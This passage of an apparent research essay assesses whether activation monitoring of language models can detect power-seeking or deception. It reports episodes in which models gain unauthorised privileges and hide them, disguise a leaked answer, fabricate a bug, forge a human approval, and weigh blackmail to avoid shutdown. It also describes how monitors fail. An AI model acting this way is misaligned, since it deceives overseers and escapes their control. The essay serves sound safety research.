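*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) takes a more favourable view. It tried different sets of facts in the training data, found that the choice explained only 2.5% of the variation in performance, and interprets this as evidence that probes detect intent rather than content. I don't think this answers the objection, because the two halves of a training pair contain the same fact and differ in the instruction. A probe can therefore ignore the facts and still learn to react to instructions about dishonesty.

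*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) has evidence suggesting that its lie detector relied heavily on the instruction to deceive. When an instruction told a Llama model to deceive, the detector ranked the deceptive reply above the truthful one at least 90% of the time. When the model deceived without an instruction, the figure was between 53% and 72%, where guessing would give 50%. There were only 122 uninstructed cases for the larger model and 271 for the smaller one, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the gap is large.

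Newer probes may do better. *Telling FIBS* (2026) argues that its probes detect sabotage effectively and catch deception that a model doesn't put into words. In *AgentDecept* (2026), which tests agents under pressure, a probe for falsified claims ranked a falsified transcript above an honest one about 98% of the time. But when the threshold was set to flag 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught only 56.8% of falsified transcripts, and when it was set to flag 1%, the probe caught 18.9%.

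Those false alarm rates are per turn, and agents take many turns. If an alarm on any turn flags the whole transcript, and turns are independent, the first monitor would flag about 45% of benign 30-turn transcripts.

The AgentDecept probe also read activations from a different model than the one that acted. Gemini produced the transcripts, and the researchers replayed them through GLM-4.7-Flash to get the activations. Because GLM had not falsified anything itself, the probe could at most have detected its recognition of Gemini's deception, which is what the situational reading would predict.

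### What one firing is worth

Knowing how often a feature fires in harmless models still doesn't tell an engineer how likely it is that her model is disposed to seek power. She also needs to know how common such models are. In another invented example, a feature fires on 40% of samples from models with the disposition and 2% of samples from models without it, and 1% of models have the disposition. She takes one sample from her model, and the feature fires. By Bayes' theorem,

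$$P(\text{disposed} \mid \text{fires}) = \frac{0.01 \times 0.40}{0.01 \times 0.40 + 0.99 \times 0.02} = \frac{0.0040}{0.0238} \approx 0.17$$

Suppose that 100 out of 10,000 models are disposed to seek power, and that the feature fires in 40 of them. It also fires in 198 of the other 9,900. So only 40 of the 238 models in which the feature fires are disposed to seek power. The firing raises the probability of that disposition from 1% to about 17%, which is enough to justify investigating a model but not to conclude that it is disposed to seek power.

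Fewer false alarms would help much more than better detection. If the feature fired on every sample from disposed models, the probability would rise only to 34%. If it fired on 0.1% of samples from harmless models instead of 2%, the probability would be 80%.

Whether taking more samples from the same model helps depends on how false alarms are distributed among harmless models. If every harmless model has the same 2% chance of a false alarm on each sample, three firings in a row would raise the probability that the model is disposed to almost 99%. But the 2% could instead be an average over harmless models that differ. Suppose that one in twenty carries a trace from its training, like the models that represented cake on random web pages, and that the feature fires on 40% of its samples and never fires in the other nineteen. The feature then fires as often in the models with the trace as in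 the disposed ones, so the probability stays at 17% no matter how many samples the engineer takes.

Nobody knows the real values of these numbers for power. The detection rate is especially hard to estimate because researchers usually measure it on models they have told to misbehave. Cooney and colleagues also tried their version of the Goldowsky-Dill probe on models they had trained to hide something. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on lies and on honest replies, fell from 0.85 to 0.52, and guessing would score 0.5.

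### Control conditions and the history of ape language

In the 1970s, some researchers believed they had taught apes to use language. Washoe, a chimpanzee who had learned 132 signs, saw a swan and signed "water bird". The story became famous, but nobody had worked out how often she would put two suitable signs together by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace hoped to show that his own chimpanzee, Nim, could use language. He recorded and counted all of Nim's exchanges with his trainers, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim's signs.

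Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, argue that research on AI scheming (the covert pursuit of goals that people didn't intend) was repeating these mistakes. They criticise it for relying on anecdotes, lacking hypotheses and control conditions, having unclear theory, and describing results in terms of what models want or understand. They exempt some studies from some of these criticisms, and say they don't mean to dismiss the risk.

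The need for controls applies most directly to studies of activations. A study needs a null hypothesis, a more ordinary explanation that the experiment could rule out. Perfect behaviour is a poor null hypothesis because models also make random errors. One study of chess-playing agents counted unexpected moves as possible attempts to confuse the opponent, but a move can also be unexpected because it is a mistake. In another study, researchers instructed models to underperform on tests and the models did, which is consistent with models simply following instructions.

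Summerfield and colleagues also suggest changing the story while keeping the structure. A model that wavers between instructions to finish its task and to shut down sounds as if it is fighting for survival. A model could waver in the same way after being told to recommend one dessert and learning that another is better, without alarming anyone.

If "power" appeared in a readout for a recipe, that would be an anecdote, much like "water bird". The equivalent of the dessert test would be to compare the power feature with a few hundred others from the same SAE that fire about as often on general text but have dull labels, such as "sourdough" or "bus timetables". If these also activate on unrelated prompts at about the same rate, the power feature isn't doing anything unusual.

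A comparison model is just as important, as some of Cooney and colleagues' interviews with models show. They asked a model trained to exploit the biases of reward models whether it had a secret objective to take over the world, and it answered yes. It answered no when they asked whether it had a hidden goal to gain power over humanity. The first answer might still have worried an auditor, but ordinary Llama 3.3 70B, which had no such training, also answered yes when they asked whether it had a hidden objective. Although these are answers rather than activations, an activation can mislead in the same way if nobody checks whether it also occurs in an ordinary model.

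One objection to strict standards is that the evidence may arrive too late if the danger is real. Gupta and colleagues reply that weak evidence can justify monitoring and further investigation, as long as nobody describes it as settled. The critique in Lessons from a Chimp dates from 2025. Since then, von Klinski and colleagues have cited a 2026 incident report from the AI Security Institute as a case of models manipulating real people, so we shouldn't assume such behaviour happens only in contrived tests. Studies of activations still need controls, because a real incident doesn't show what a feature means when it activates on a recipe.

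Someone also has to decide which cases count as false alarms. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) gives the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to fool its owner, or it may only have learned that whining opens the door. One way to find out is to see whether it gives up when the owner is plainly sceptical. Similarly, an agent that raises its own spending limit may be seeking control, or may have learned that raising limits makes errors go away. Smith and colleagues recommend putting a model in closely related situations where its beliefs differ, and observing how its actions change.

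### A four-cell test

A similar test for activations would separately vary whether the prompt mentions power and whether it gives the model a chance to gain any. Evidence from deception probes suggests that it is easy to mistake a mention of power for a chance to gain it.

Suppose an agent with access to a settings file receives the request "Please correct the spelling in this file". The file contains a paragraph of sample text, about either a general who seizes power or an apple harvest, followed by one setting. The setting controls how many hours a day either the agent or the office printer may run. The agent can change it, but the request doesn't call for that. Of the four possible prompts, only the two about the harvest are strictly benign, since the others mention power.

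The researcher measures the power feature at the setting and while the agent writes its edit, but not while it reads the paragraph, where any model would need to represent the general's ambitions. The three readings then predict:

| Contents of the file | Standing disposition | Topical association | Situational assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest, printer's hours (no mention, no chance) | Active if the model keeps the aim available throughout, otherwise quiet | Quiet | Quiet |
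| General, printer's hours (mention, no chance) | Same as for the harvest and printer | Active | Mostly quiet, since the edit gives nobody power |
| Harvest, agent's hours (no mention, chance) | Active | Quiet | Active |
| General, agent's hours (mention and chance) | Active | Active | Active |

The setting differs by one word, "agent" or "printer", so the vocabulary hardly changes. In this way, the test is similar to the Tylenol prompts, where changing the dose changed what the message meant.

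To summarise the results, let $r_{mc}$ be the share of prompts on which the feature fires, where $m$ is 1 if the prompt mentions power and $c$ is 1 if it offers a chance. The average effects are

$$\text{mention} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(r_{10} - r_{00}) + (r_{11} - r_{01})\big], \qquad \text{chance} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(r_{01} - r_{00}) + (r_{11} - r_{10})\big]$$

With invented rates of 2% for neither, 30% for mention alone, 3% for chance alone and 33% for both, the average effect of mention is 29 percentage points and the average effect of chance is 2. That would strongly favour topical association. Swapping the rates for mention alone and chance alone would swap the two effects, and that result would count against topical association.

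The test is much worse at separating a disposition to seek power from an assessment that power is available. Both explanations predict that the feature will be active when the agent could extend its own hours, because a model has to detect that opportunity whether or not it acts on it. Their predictions differ only on the two prompts that offer no such opportunity, and only if the model represents its aim all the time. A trace from narrow training could also make the feature active on those two prompts, and would probably raise the activation rate on all four. It would therefore help to run the same prompts on a model that reliably leaves such settings unchanged, and on one that was trained on a lot of text about power without becoming more inclined to seek it.

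Gurnee and colleagues gave their cheating model 40 coding prompts. None was about deception and only half offered a chance to cheat, so they already cover part of this design for deception. Nobody seems to have run a similar test for power-seeking.

A proper version would need many different files and many kinds of opportunity, such as spending limits, access lists and the power to approve one's own work. Otherwise the result might apply only to running hours. The researchers should also choose the feature, tokens and threshold before seeing the results, using a separate set of ordinary prompts to set the threshold.

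Researchers could then keep the prompt fixed and vary only what the model does. Von Klinski and colleagues did something similar with models playing characters such as a flat-earther. Many probes seemed to work when true answers followed an ordinary prompt and false answers followed the character's prompt. When both kinds of answer followed the character's prompt, the score of one Goldowsky-Dill probe fell from 0.86 to 0.44, where 0.5 is chance, so its earlier score probably came from the difference in prompts. A drawback of this method is that the model didn't write the true answers in that context. Telling FIBS avoids this by running the same prompt up to 16 times and keeping questions on which the model answered both honestly and deceptively.

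For the settings file, researchers could run the prompts that give the agent a chance to extend its own hours many times, then compare the runs in which it does so with those in which it only corrects the spelling. If the power feature is equally active in both, it responds to the opportunity but doesn't predict whether the agent will take it.

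## What activation monitoring has found in production models

Nobody appears to have run the settings-file test on a commercial model. But Anthropic has read the activations of its production models during training, coding work and safety tests, and has published some of the episodes that caught its attention. Nobody had planted a flaw in these models, so the main objection to model organisms doesn't apply.

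### Features tracked during training

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks published in April 2026, describes the company's first attempt to monitor activations on a large scale during training. The researchers trained an SAE on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. They used pairs of contrasting texts to find features for concepts including reward hacking, unsafe behaviour, deception, evaluation awareness (recognising that one is being tested) and distress. The card doesn't name power-seeking among these concepts, but the researchers also added features they had noticed while reading individual transcripts.

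Anthropic periodically sampled transcripts from post-training and recorded each feature's highest activation in each transcript. It flagged a transcript if this maximum fell in the 99th percentile relative to a separate calibration set. A threshold like this is guaranteed to flag some ordinary text. Using the maximum also makes long transcripts more likely to be flagged, because each feature has more chances to spike. Anthropic doesn't say what the calibration set contained, so it is hard to know whether the set corrected for this.

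A pipeline built on Claude then sorted the flagged transcripts into clusters and threw out those where a feature had fired for an uninteresting reason, such as the model only reading about the concept or writing fiction in which a character invoked it. Anthropic's researchers filtered the remaining clusters for notable or concerning behaviour and read the worst ones themselves.

The clusters Anthropic discarded would be more useful here than the ones it kept. They contain activations that came from the topic of a text or from a character in a story, as two of the three readings predict. Anthropic evidently found enough of them to need a filter, but it doesn't report what share of the flags they made up. If the share was small, a flag would usually mean that the model had done something worth looking at, but the larger it was, the less a flag would mean until somebody had read the transcript.

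The card describes three of the flagged episodes. In one, Mythos Preview searched the filesystem for files about how its task would be scored, and eventually found the grading criteria. A "strategic manipulation" feature was active during the search. In another, the model had a task in a web browser, decided its tools weren't sufficient, and found a way to run system commands even though it had not been given a tool for this. Features for "snooping and stealthy investigation" and "security bypass" were active as it considered the plan and carried it out.

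In the third episode, the model had to delete some files as part of a code change, but a bug in the training scenario left it without a tool for deleting them. It emptied the files instead, which was a valid solution. While it was considering this, a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active. Nobody had forbidden anything, so the feature can't have been tracking a real offence. In Anthropic's interpretation, the model treated the missing tool as an implied restriction and represented getting around it as wrong. The company worried that rewarding the episode might teach the model to ignore restrictions in general.

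At least two of these episodes began with an ordinary request, which makes them more relevant than most safety tests. But in all three, the features were active while the model was planning or doing something questionable. The card doesn't indicate that the features were already active when the model received the request, as they might be if the model had a standing aim.

Anthropic says it sometimes fixed training problems that the monitoring revealed, but never trained the model on the feature activations directly. Such training could have made the results misleading, because a model rewarded for keeping its "deception" feature inactive might learn to deceive without activating it.

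### Two cover-ups

Anthropic also examined two internal coding sessions in which earlier versions of Mythos Preview broke a rule and then hid the violation. Anthropic says it has not seen this behaviour in the final version.

In one session, the model lacked permission to edit files it needed to change. After a long search for workarounds, it found a way to run code with privileges it wasn't supposed to have, and called the approach "sneaky". It wrote the code to disable itself afterwards, with a comment saying that this would keep later file comparisons clean. A feature for concealed or deceptive actions activated as the model wrote the line that triggered the exploit, and features for strategic manipulation activated during the cleanup.

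This is roughly what the agent with the full disk would have done if it had added itself to the other team's group and then hidden the change. Of these cases, it is probably the closest to power-seeking, but it still falls short because the model sought the access to finish its task and didn't try to keep it. The features that activated were about backdoors, malware and concealment, and Anthropic mentions none about power or control.

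In the other session, the model had instructions not to read certain database records because they contained the answer to its task. While debugging something else, it wrote an overly broad search that returned the answer. It submitted the leaked figure without disclosing where it came from, and widened the confidence interval to make it look "tight but not implausibly tight".

No concerning features were active when the model wrote the search, which suggests that the leak was an accident. Features for cheating and possessing privileged information became strongly active once the answer appeared. Features for avoiding suspicion and strategic manipulation were active when the model chose its interval.

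This timing favours the situational reading. If the model had been looking for a chance to cheat all along, and the SAE could detect that aim, we would expect some sign of it before the leak. Topic alone doesn't explain the change very well either, because the model already had the instruction about forbidden records when it wrote the search. By the end, however, the model was reasoning in plain words about how to avoid looking suspicious, which anyone reading the transcript would have caught, so the features added little.

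### Four cases from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic tested it for misbehaviour. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* applies the Jacobian lens to four of the resulting transcripts:

| What the model did | Words in the J-lens readout |
|---|---|
| Failed to find a bug in an operating system kernel, so inserted one and prepared to present it as a discovery | "panic" as it changed course, then "fake" on the word "add" |
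| Edited the file containing a system's performance score when asked to improve the system | "manipulation" as it typed the false values, "realistic" as it decided to make the edit |
| Replaced a tool's wrong output with the right value and didn't tell the user | "hiding" as it called the tool, "secret" just after the wrong output appeared |
| Had a subagent (a helper model it had launched) approve its action, then passed the approval off as a human's | "fake" and "fraud" as it wrote the message, "unsafe" as it acted |

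The kernel case is the most striking because "fake" appeared in the readout before the model had written any word connected with deception. It stayed there the whole time the model alternated between fabricating the bug and making one more honest attempt. This makes the episode hard to explain as an honest mistake.

The bug was fake, and a model inventing a plausible bug presumably has to keep track of that, so the word "fake" doesn't establish an intention to deceive. The word might also appear if a teacher openly asked for a planted bug as an exercise for her students, which researchers could check by giving the model that request and comparing the readouts. If "fake" were just as prominent, it would reflect an accurate description of the bug. If "panic" disappeared, that word might be better evidence of what had gone wrong in the original session.

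The tool case shows how a word can come from the prompt. "Hiding" appeared before the tool had returned anything, so the model had nothing to hide yet. Gurnee and colleagues attribute the word to the system prompt (the instructions at the start of the conversation), which described tool calls as private. "Secret" is harder to explain this way, because it appeared immediately after the wrong output.

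The self-approval case is the most relevant to power, because the model removed a human check on its actions by issuing its own permission. Even in this case, Gurnee and colleagues report words about fraud and safety in the readout but mention none about power or control.

Words about survival did appear in a test of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model played an email assistant that learns of an executive's affair and of his plan to decommission it that day. Before the model wrote anything, the readout included "leverage" and the first part of "blackmail" as the model read about the affair, then "threat", "survival", "shutdown" and "preservation" when it reached the decommissioning announcement. Both the topical and situational readings predict most of these words, since the emails are about a shutdown and a compromising secret. The readout also included "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt,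 so the model may have been assessing what it took to be a story.

### Nanda's review

In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (July 2026), Neel Nanda accepts the J-lens paper's central scientific claim, that models have a kind of working memory for intermediate steps and that the lens gives access to some of it.

Nanda's team replicated the work on Qwen 3.6 27B with a lens built from only 25 passages of text. The core claims held up, but the individual experiments gave mixed results. The lens worked on tests involving typing errors and several languages. Swapping words in the working memory had a weak effect on what the model reported. The poetry and arithmetic experiments failed to replicate, and Nanda thinks this could be because his team made mistakes or because Qwen is a weaker model. None of the replications he lists tested for deception, hidden aims or power, so they support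 the lens as a tool but don't add new safety examples.

Nanda doesn't think the four Opus 4.6 cases are strong evidence that the lens is useful in practice. He considers them circumstantial evidence that it could help monitor for hidden deception, but again expects many false positives, because the method makes errors or because people misinterpret it.

He was much more impressed by the case in which Claude Opus 4.5 ignored fabricated search results. From the transcript, he would not have guessed that the model had taken the results for a prompt injection (an attempt to hide instructions in the material a model reads), but the lens listed "injection". In the Opus 4.6 cases, by contrast, the transcripts already showed what the model had done.

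This fits his view of the lens as a source of hypotheses, which he expects to be less useful for finding out which hypothesis is right. He would treat a suspicious word as some evidence, but he wouldn't be surprised if the lens didn't help in a particular investigation. He adds that basically no existing interpretability technique meets a higher standard.

### Natural language autoencoders

A feature label or a word in a readout doesn't show who is deceiving whom. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that turns an activation into several short passages of text. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of one of the words in its prompt and writes a description of it. The reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation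 from the description alone.

Training makes the rebuilt activation as close as possible to the original. With $h$ for the activation, AV for the verbalizer and AR for the reconstructor, the average error and the score that the researchers report are

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(\mathrm{AV}(h))\rVert^2, \qquad \text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h}\rVert^2}$$

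Here $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. FVE, the fraction of variance explained, is 0 if the reconstructor does no better than always outputting the average, and 1 if it rebuilds every activation perfectly.

Both networks start as copies of the model under study. A fresh copy writes nonsense when given an activation because it has never received one as input, so the researchers first train the pair on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of ordinary texts. This brings the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. The verbalizer is then rewarded for descriptions that help the reconstructor reproduce the activation accurately, while the reconstructor learns from its errors. The finished NLAs score between 0.6 and 0.8.

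This objective doesn't reward the verbalizer for writing truthful descriptions, or even readable English, so the two networks could in principle develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by shuffling the points in the descriptions, paraphrasing them and translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so the ordinary meaning seems to carry most of the information.

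In one case from the Mythos Preview card, the verbalizer's descriptions helped interpret the feature labels. A safety classifier, a separate system that screens the model's actions, had stopped the model from putting a dangerous setting into a script. The model agreed that the block was right, then planned to leave a place where the user could add the setting later. While it wrote this plan, features for evasion, secrecy and policy violation fired, although the text mentioned none of these things. But the verbalizer's descriptions from the first block presented the workaround as legitimate, with phrases such as "the task legitimately requires this exact pattern". Anthropic concludes that the features tracked the fact that the model was getting around a check, not a belief that doing so was wrong. After a second block, the model wrote a clean script.

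This is the distinction between a concept and an attitude, which Chalmers thought would be hard to detect with probes. It can be expressed in a sentence but not in a one-word label, though the sentence may still be inaccurate.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLAs make false claims at a substantial rate, and that more training didn't reduce the rate. Given a passage about Korean historical records, for example, the verbalizer named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Claims about a passage's general theme were right more often than claims about its details, and claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Removing a true claim from a description worsened the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true.

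The researchers could check only the verbalizer's claims about the text. During the permissions cover-up, the verbalizer described the model's action as a "cleanup to avoid detection", which no passage of text can confirm or refute. The verbalizer is a language model that was presumably trained on many stories about break-ins, so it might add the motive that usually goes with deleting one's traces. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a verbalizer could infer more than the activation contains. Training also wouldn't penalize an invented motive if the reconstructor had learned to ignore it.

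For this reason they recommend using NLAs to form hypotheses and then checking them by other means. For example, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The NLA descriptions showed that the model represented the user as a Russian speaker well before it switched languages. The researchers therefore searched the training data and found prompts that someone had translated into English while leaving the answers in the original language. The activation came from the training data, and in this case it accompanied a real tendency to answer in the wrong language.

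Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also studied a case very similar to the tool case in the J-lens audit. Opus 4.6 had to use a tool to calculate a sum whose answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The NLA's references to deception appeared only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers take this to mean that the model was registering the mismatch and had not planned to deceive. A separate analysis of SAE features supported part of this account. It found that the model had computed 491 before calling the tool and relied more on its own answer than on the tool's.

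The results also depend on which layer is monitored. In a model with a planted aim of pleasing biased reward models, the output of an NLA trained on a layer just before the midpoint mentioned reward models. The output of NLAs trained two thirds of the way through the model often mentioned individual biases but not reward models. Anthropic's SAE for Mythos Preview was at about the same relative depth as these deeper NLAs. The models and tools differ, but the result suggests that monitoring one layer could miss an overall aim while detecting the behavior that follows from it.

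### The selection problem

Almost all of these cases were published because a feature was very active, because the model had done something odd, or both. Anthropic selected the three training episodes first by activation and then by behaviour. The cover-ups and the Opus 4.6 cases came from audits looking for misconduct. Dividing transcripts by behaviour and activation shows how much is missing:

| | Concerning feature strongly active | Concerning feature quiet |
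|---|---|---|
| Model misbehaves | Most of the published cases | Hardly any published |
| Model behaves properly | Largely unpublished, apart from cases like the emptied files | Hardly any published |

Only the bottom row would show how often these concepts activate on ordinary prompts. Finding more cases for the top left cell, however vivid, can't fill in the bottom row.

Later system cards suggest that the bottom row is very large. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that monitoring of the model's use inside the company found attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, and a few attempts to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of completions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives the same upper limit for similar conduct by Mythos 5.1, including very rare cases where it launched subagents with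 their permission checks turned off. In both cards, Anthropic says the models were trying to complete the user's task, not pursuing an independent goal.

These figures describe behaviour, not activations, but they show how rare the conduct a monitor looks for would be. Fewer than 100 in a million completions would contain it. A feature that flagged 1% of completions would produce 10,000 flags, so even if it caught every case, more than 99% of its flags would be on completions without such conduct.

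Anthropic looked for one concept, evaluation awareness, in both simulated audits and ordinary work by applying a verbalizer to Mythos Preview at the colon after "Assistant". In the simulated audits, after removing scenarios that openly mentioned testing, 7.6% of turns showed some awareness, and in most of these the model didn't mention it. In 465 transcripts from coding work inside the company, only seven of about 2,700 turns did, or roughly 0.3%. Power-seeking lacks a comparison like this, with the same model and instrument used on both suspicious and ordinary material.

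Even this comparison depends on the tool used to measure evaluation awareness. Anthropic also built a probe for it from contrasting prompts, and the probe's results were noisy and only weakly correlated with the verbalizer's. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made a similar check on Opus 4.6, sampling 50 tokens from each transcript and flagging the transcript if the description of any sampled token indicated evaluation awareness. They flagged two of 50 ordinary coding transcripts. Both were conversations about designing evaluations, so the topic accounted for both flags, at least in this small sample.

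Mythos Preview was most likely to suspect a test in scenarios such as shutdown threats and high-stakes situations where an agent had a lot of autonomy. Researchers looking for power-seeking would naturally use the same scenarios. If "survival" or "control" activates there, the model may be representing the apparent subject of the test, which is another reason to look at ordinary transcripts.

Nanda's team has tried something like this on a small scale, with a harmless concept. They noticed that Qwen's readouts on ambiguous lines of poetry contained Chinese phrases meaning "what does this mean", so they checked its readouts on other kinds of text. The phrases were much rarer on Wikipedia articles but appeared fairly often on ordinary chats, possibly because chats contain many ambiguous sentences. Anthropic could do the same for power with the 465 coding transcripts by counting how often descriptions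 of the model's activations mention gaining access or control. It could then read each case to see whether the model, the user or only the subject matter had prompted the mention.

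## Whether the representation causes behaviour

A count like that might find "gaining access" active on hundreds of ordinary coding turns even if the concept had no effect on what the model wrote. A car's low-fuel light, for example, tracks the fuel level well, but removing the bulb doesn't change how the car drives. To learn whether a concept affects what a model writes, researchers have to change the concept's representation while the model is running and see whether the output changes.

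### Steering and ablation

In steering, researchers choose a direction $v$ and add it to the activation at one or more layers, usually at every token:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

$\alpha$ sets the size of the change, and the later layers process $h'$ as if the model had computed it. If a model starts taking permissions it doesn't need when researchers add a "power" direction, that direction can produce the behaviour.

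Even if artificially activating a "power" direction makes a model take extra permissions, something else may cause that behaviour when no one intervenes. A fire alarm will empty an office, but on most days people leave because the workday is over. Likewise, a model could take extra permissions because it has learned that they prevent errors, without the "power" direction playing any part.

The size of the push also matters. A strong push, like those Templeton and colleagues used on Claude 3 Sonnet, can put a model in a state that no ordinary prompt would produce.

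Ablation works the other way round. If $w$ is a concept's direction and has length one, researchers subtract the activation's component along it:

$$h' = h - (w \cdot h)\,w$$

With the made-up numbers from the earlier probe, $w = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$ and $h = (2, 1, 5)$, the component is 2 and the ablated activation is $(0.8, -0.6, 5)$, which has no component along $w$. Mean ablation is a gentler version that sets the component to its average over many prompts, so the later layers receive input closer to what they usually get. If the model stops misbehaving, the misbehaviour seems to have depended on that direction.

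If a model stops requesting permissions when its "power" direction is removed, this shows that the direction causes the requests only if the model's unrelated abilities survive. Otherwise, the model might have stopped because it can no longer write a valid command. If removing the direction changes nothing, the direction may play no part in the behaviour, or the model may have another way to produce it.

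Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, ran into both problems in Qwen3 1.7B, a small open-weight model. They picked three features that were active when the model answered questions such as "what fascinates you?". The features' labels concerned philosophy of mind, disclaimers about being an AI, and wonder at the cosmos. When the researchers suppressed any one of them, by steering with a negative $\alpha$, the model could still write a recipe for tomato soup. When they suppressed all three together, the recipe was still grammatical but had placeholders instead of content. Someone would have concluded that cooking didn't depend on these features after testing them only singly, and might have taken them for cooking features after testing only the three together.

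To check whether any change of that size would do the same damage, the researchers also steered with random directions that distorted the activations equally. Placeholder text appeared in 7 of 72 replies with the three features suppressed, and in 6 of 2,400 with random directions, so the damage depended on which directions they used. The random directions still reduced the variety of words in the replies by about a third. In some conditions, variety fell to a third of normal, but the standard checks, which look for loops and odd lengths, detected no broken text.

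### The toxic persona feature

The most thorough causal work on a worrying feature is OpenAI's study of emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues had found that GPT-4o gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code after it was fine-tuned on code with deliberate security flaws. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect by training models on bad advice in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance, with 6,000 examples in each. When asked for ways to make money quickly, the model trained on bad car advice gave suggestions that included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

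To find out what had changed inside, the researchers compared the models before and after fine-tuning. They used an SAE with 2.1 million features, which they had trained on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model. The comparison had four steps:

1. Run the original and the fine-tuned model on 44 prompts that might bring out misalignment, and subtract each feature's average activation in the first from its average in the second.
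2. Keep the 1,000 features that increased most, averaged over nine misaligned models.
3. Steer the original model with each of these, take the 40 that make it most misaligned, and find the strongest push for each that leaves no more than 10% of replies incoherent.
4. Keep the ten that control misalignment best, and read the texts on which they fire.

The feature with the largest effect had the tenth-largest increase, so it is numbered #10. On web text, it fires most strongly on quotations from morally questionable characters, such as two wartime airmen joking about shooting at mansions. On chats, it fires on jailbreaks (prompts meant to get a model to ignore its rules), especially those that tell the model to play a character without scruples. Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" feature because it seems to represent a type of character rather than a single trait.

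Adding this direction to the original GPT-4o made it misaligned. When offered one wish, the steered model asked for "unlimited control over the lives of all people", and when asked to design a religion, it put power over others at the centre. Subtracting the direction from the misaligned models made them behave better. Together, these results are much stronger evidence than either alone, because the direction can produce the behaviour in a model that lacks it and also seems to sustain it in models that have it. However, subtracting a direction strongly can do more than remove it, because the activation can go past zero and introduce something new, such as an unusually mild character.

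The misalignment score counts malicious intent to harm or control people and the promotion of illegal or unethical acts. Merely expressing a desire for more power doesn't count, so the score doesn't measure power-seeking, even though the replies about control are vivid. Only five of the 44 prompts (about 11%) belong to the power-seeking category, and the largest category is health.

The increase in feature #10 perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones across all the kinds of training data in the main comparison. For some of the ten features, average activation on a single prompt was enough to classify a model accurately. This worked better on prompts designed to bring out misalignment than on unrelated everyday requests from Alpaca.

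The researchers also ran a chat model on 15,000 Alpaca requests, and feature #10 activated very little. Its peak activation distinguished persona jailbreaks from these requests with a score of 0.96, where guessing would score 0.5. This is one of the few published results on how much a feature with a demonstrated effect on bad behaviour activates on ordinary prompts.

The toxic persona feature (#10) was more active in two cases where the main test found no misalignment. When only 5% of the training examples were bad, its activation increased substantially while the misalignment score stayed at zero. Misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. A version of GPT-4o that had learned to cheat on coding tasks also scored zero, yet the feature was more active in it than in a comparison model, and it deceived users and sabotaged oversight more often in other tests.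 However, fine-tuning on answers written by people sometimes produced misaligned replies with little activation of the feature. Wang and colleagues think this was a different effect, since those models had also become incoherent.

*Persona Features* concentrates on features that increased, while OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (December 2025) covers those that decreased. The feature that decreased most is most active on the marker that opens each of the assistant's replies. Steering it back up reduced misalignment to below 1% in all the misaligned models, with fewer than 1% of replies incoherent. Yet many of the features that could restore good behaviour did little to produce bad behaviour when the researchers steered them down in the original model. So a monitor that watched only for villainous features could miss the features that had decreased, and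 a test that steered in only one direction could give the wrong idea of what a feature does.

Other researchers replicated part of this on two open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, after fine-tuning each on bad medical advice. They found similar features, including one for an evil persona that activates on jailbreaks. When they asked Llama what it would do as ruler of the world, steering with a feature for psychological manipulation made it talk about controlling what people read and wear. Removing ten features at a single layer significantly reduced misaligned replies and left the text coherent, but some misalignment remained.

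The replication also included a comparison model trained on good medical advice. Many of the same alarming features became stronger in that model too, though by less. One loose explanation is that chat training suppresses these features and any further training lifts the suppression a little. An engineer who sees a "manipulation" feature become stronger after fine-tuning therefore needs to know how much it would have strengthened after fine-tuning on harmless data.

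### Which features contributed to a reply

The OpenAI method starts with the features whose activation changed most, but these may not include the ones that matter most for the behaviour. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) addresses this by using attribution, which estimates how much each feature contributed to a particular reply.

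They start from the loss $L$, a number that gets smaller as the model finds the reply more probable. Let $h_t$ be the activation at token $t$ of the prompt, $\bar{h}$ the average activation over many prompts, $d_i$ the direction of feature $i$, and $g_t$ the gradient, which describes how the loss changes with small changes to $h_t$. The feature's attribution at that token is

$$\delta_{i,t} = -(g_t \cdot d_i)\,\big((h_t - \bar{h}) \cdot d_i\big)$$

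The first factor measures how much each extra unit of activation along the feature's direction lowers the loss. The second measures how much the activation along that direction exceeds its average. Their product approximates how much the loss would rise under mean ablation, without running the model again for each of two million features.

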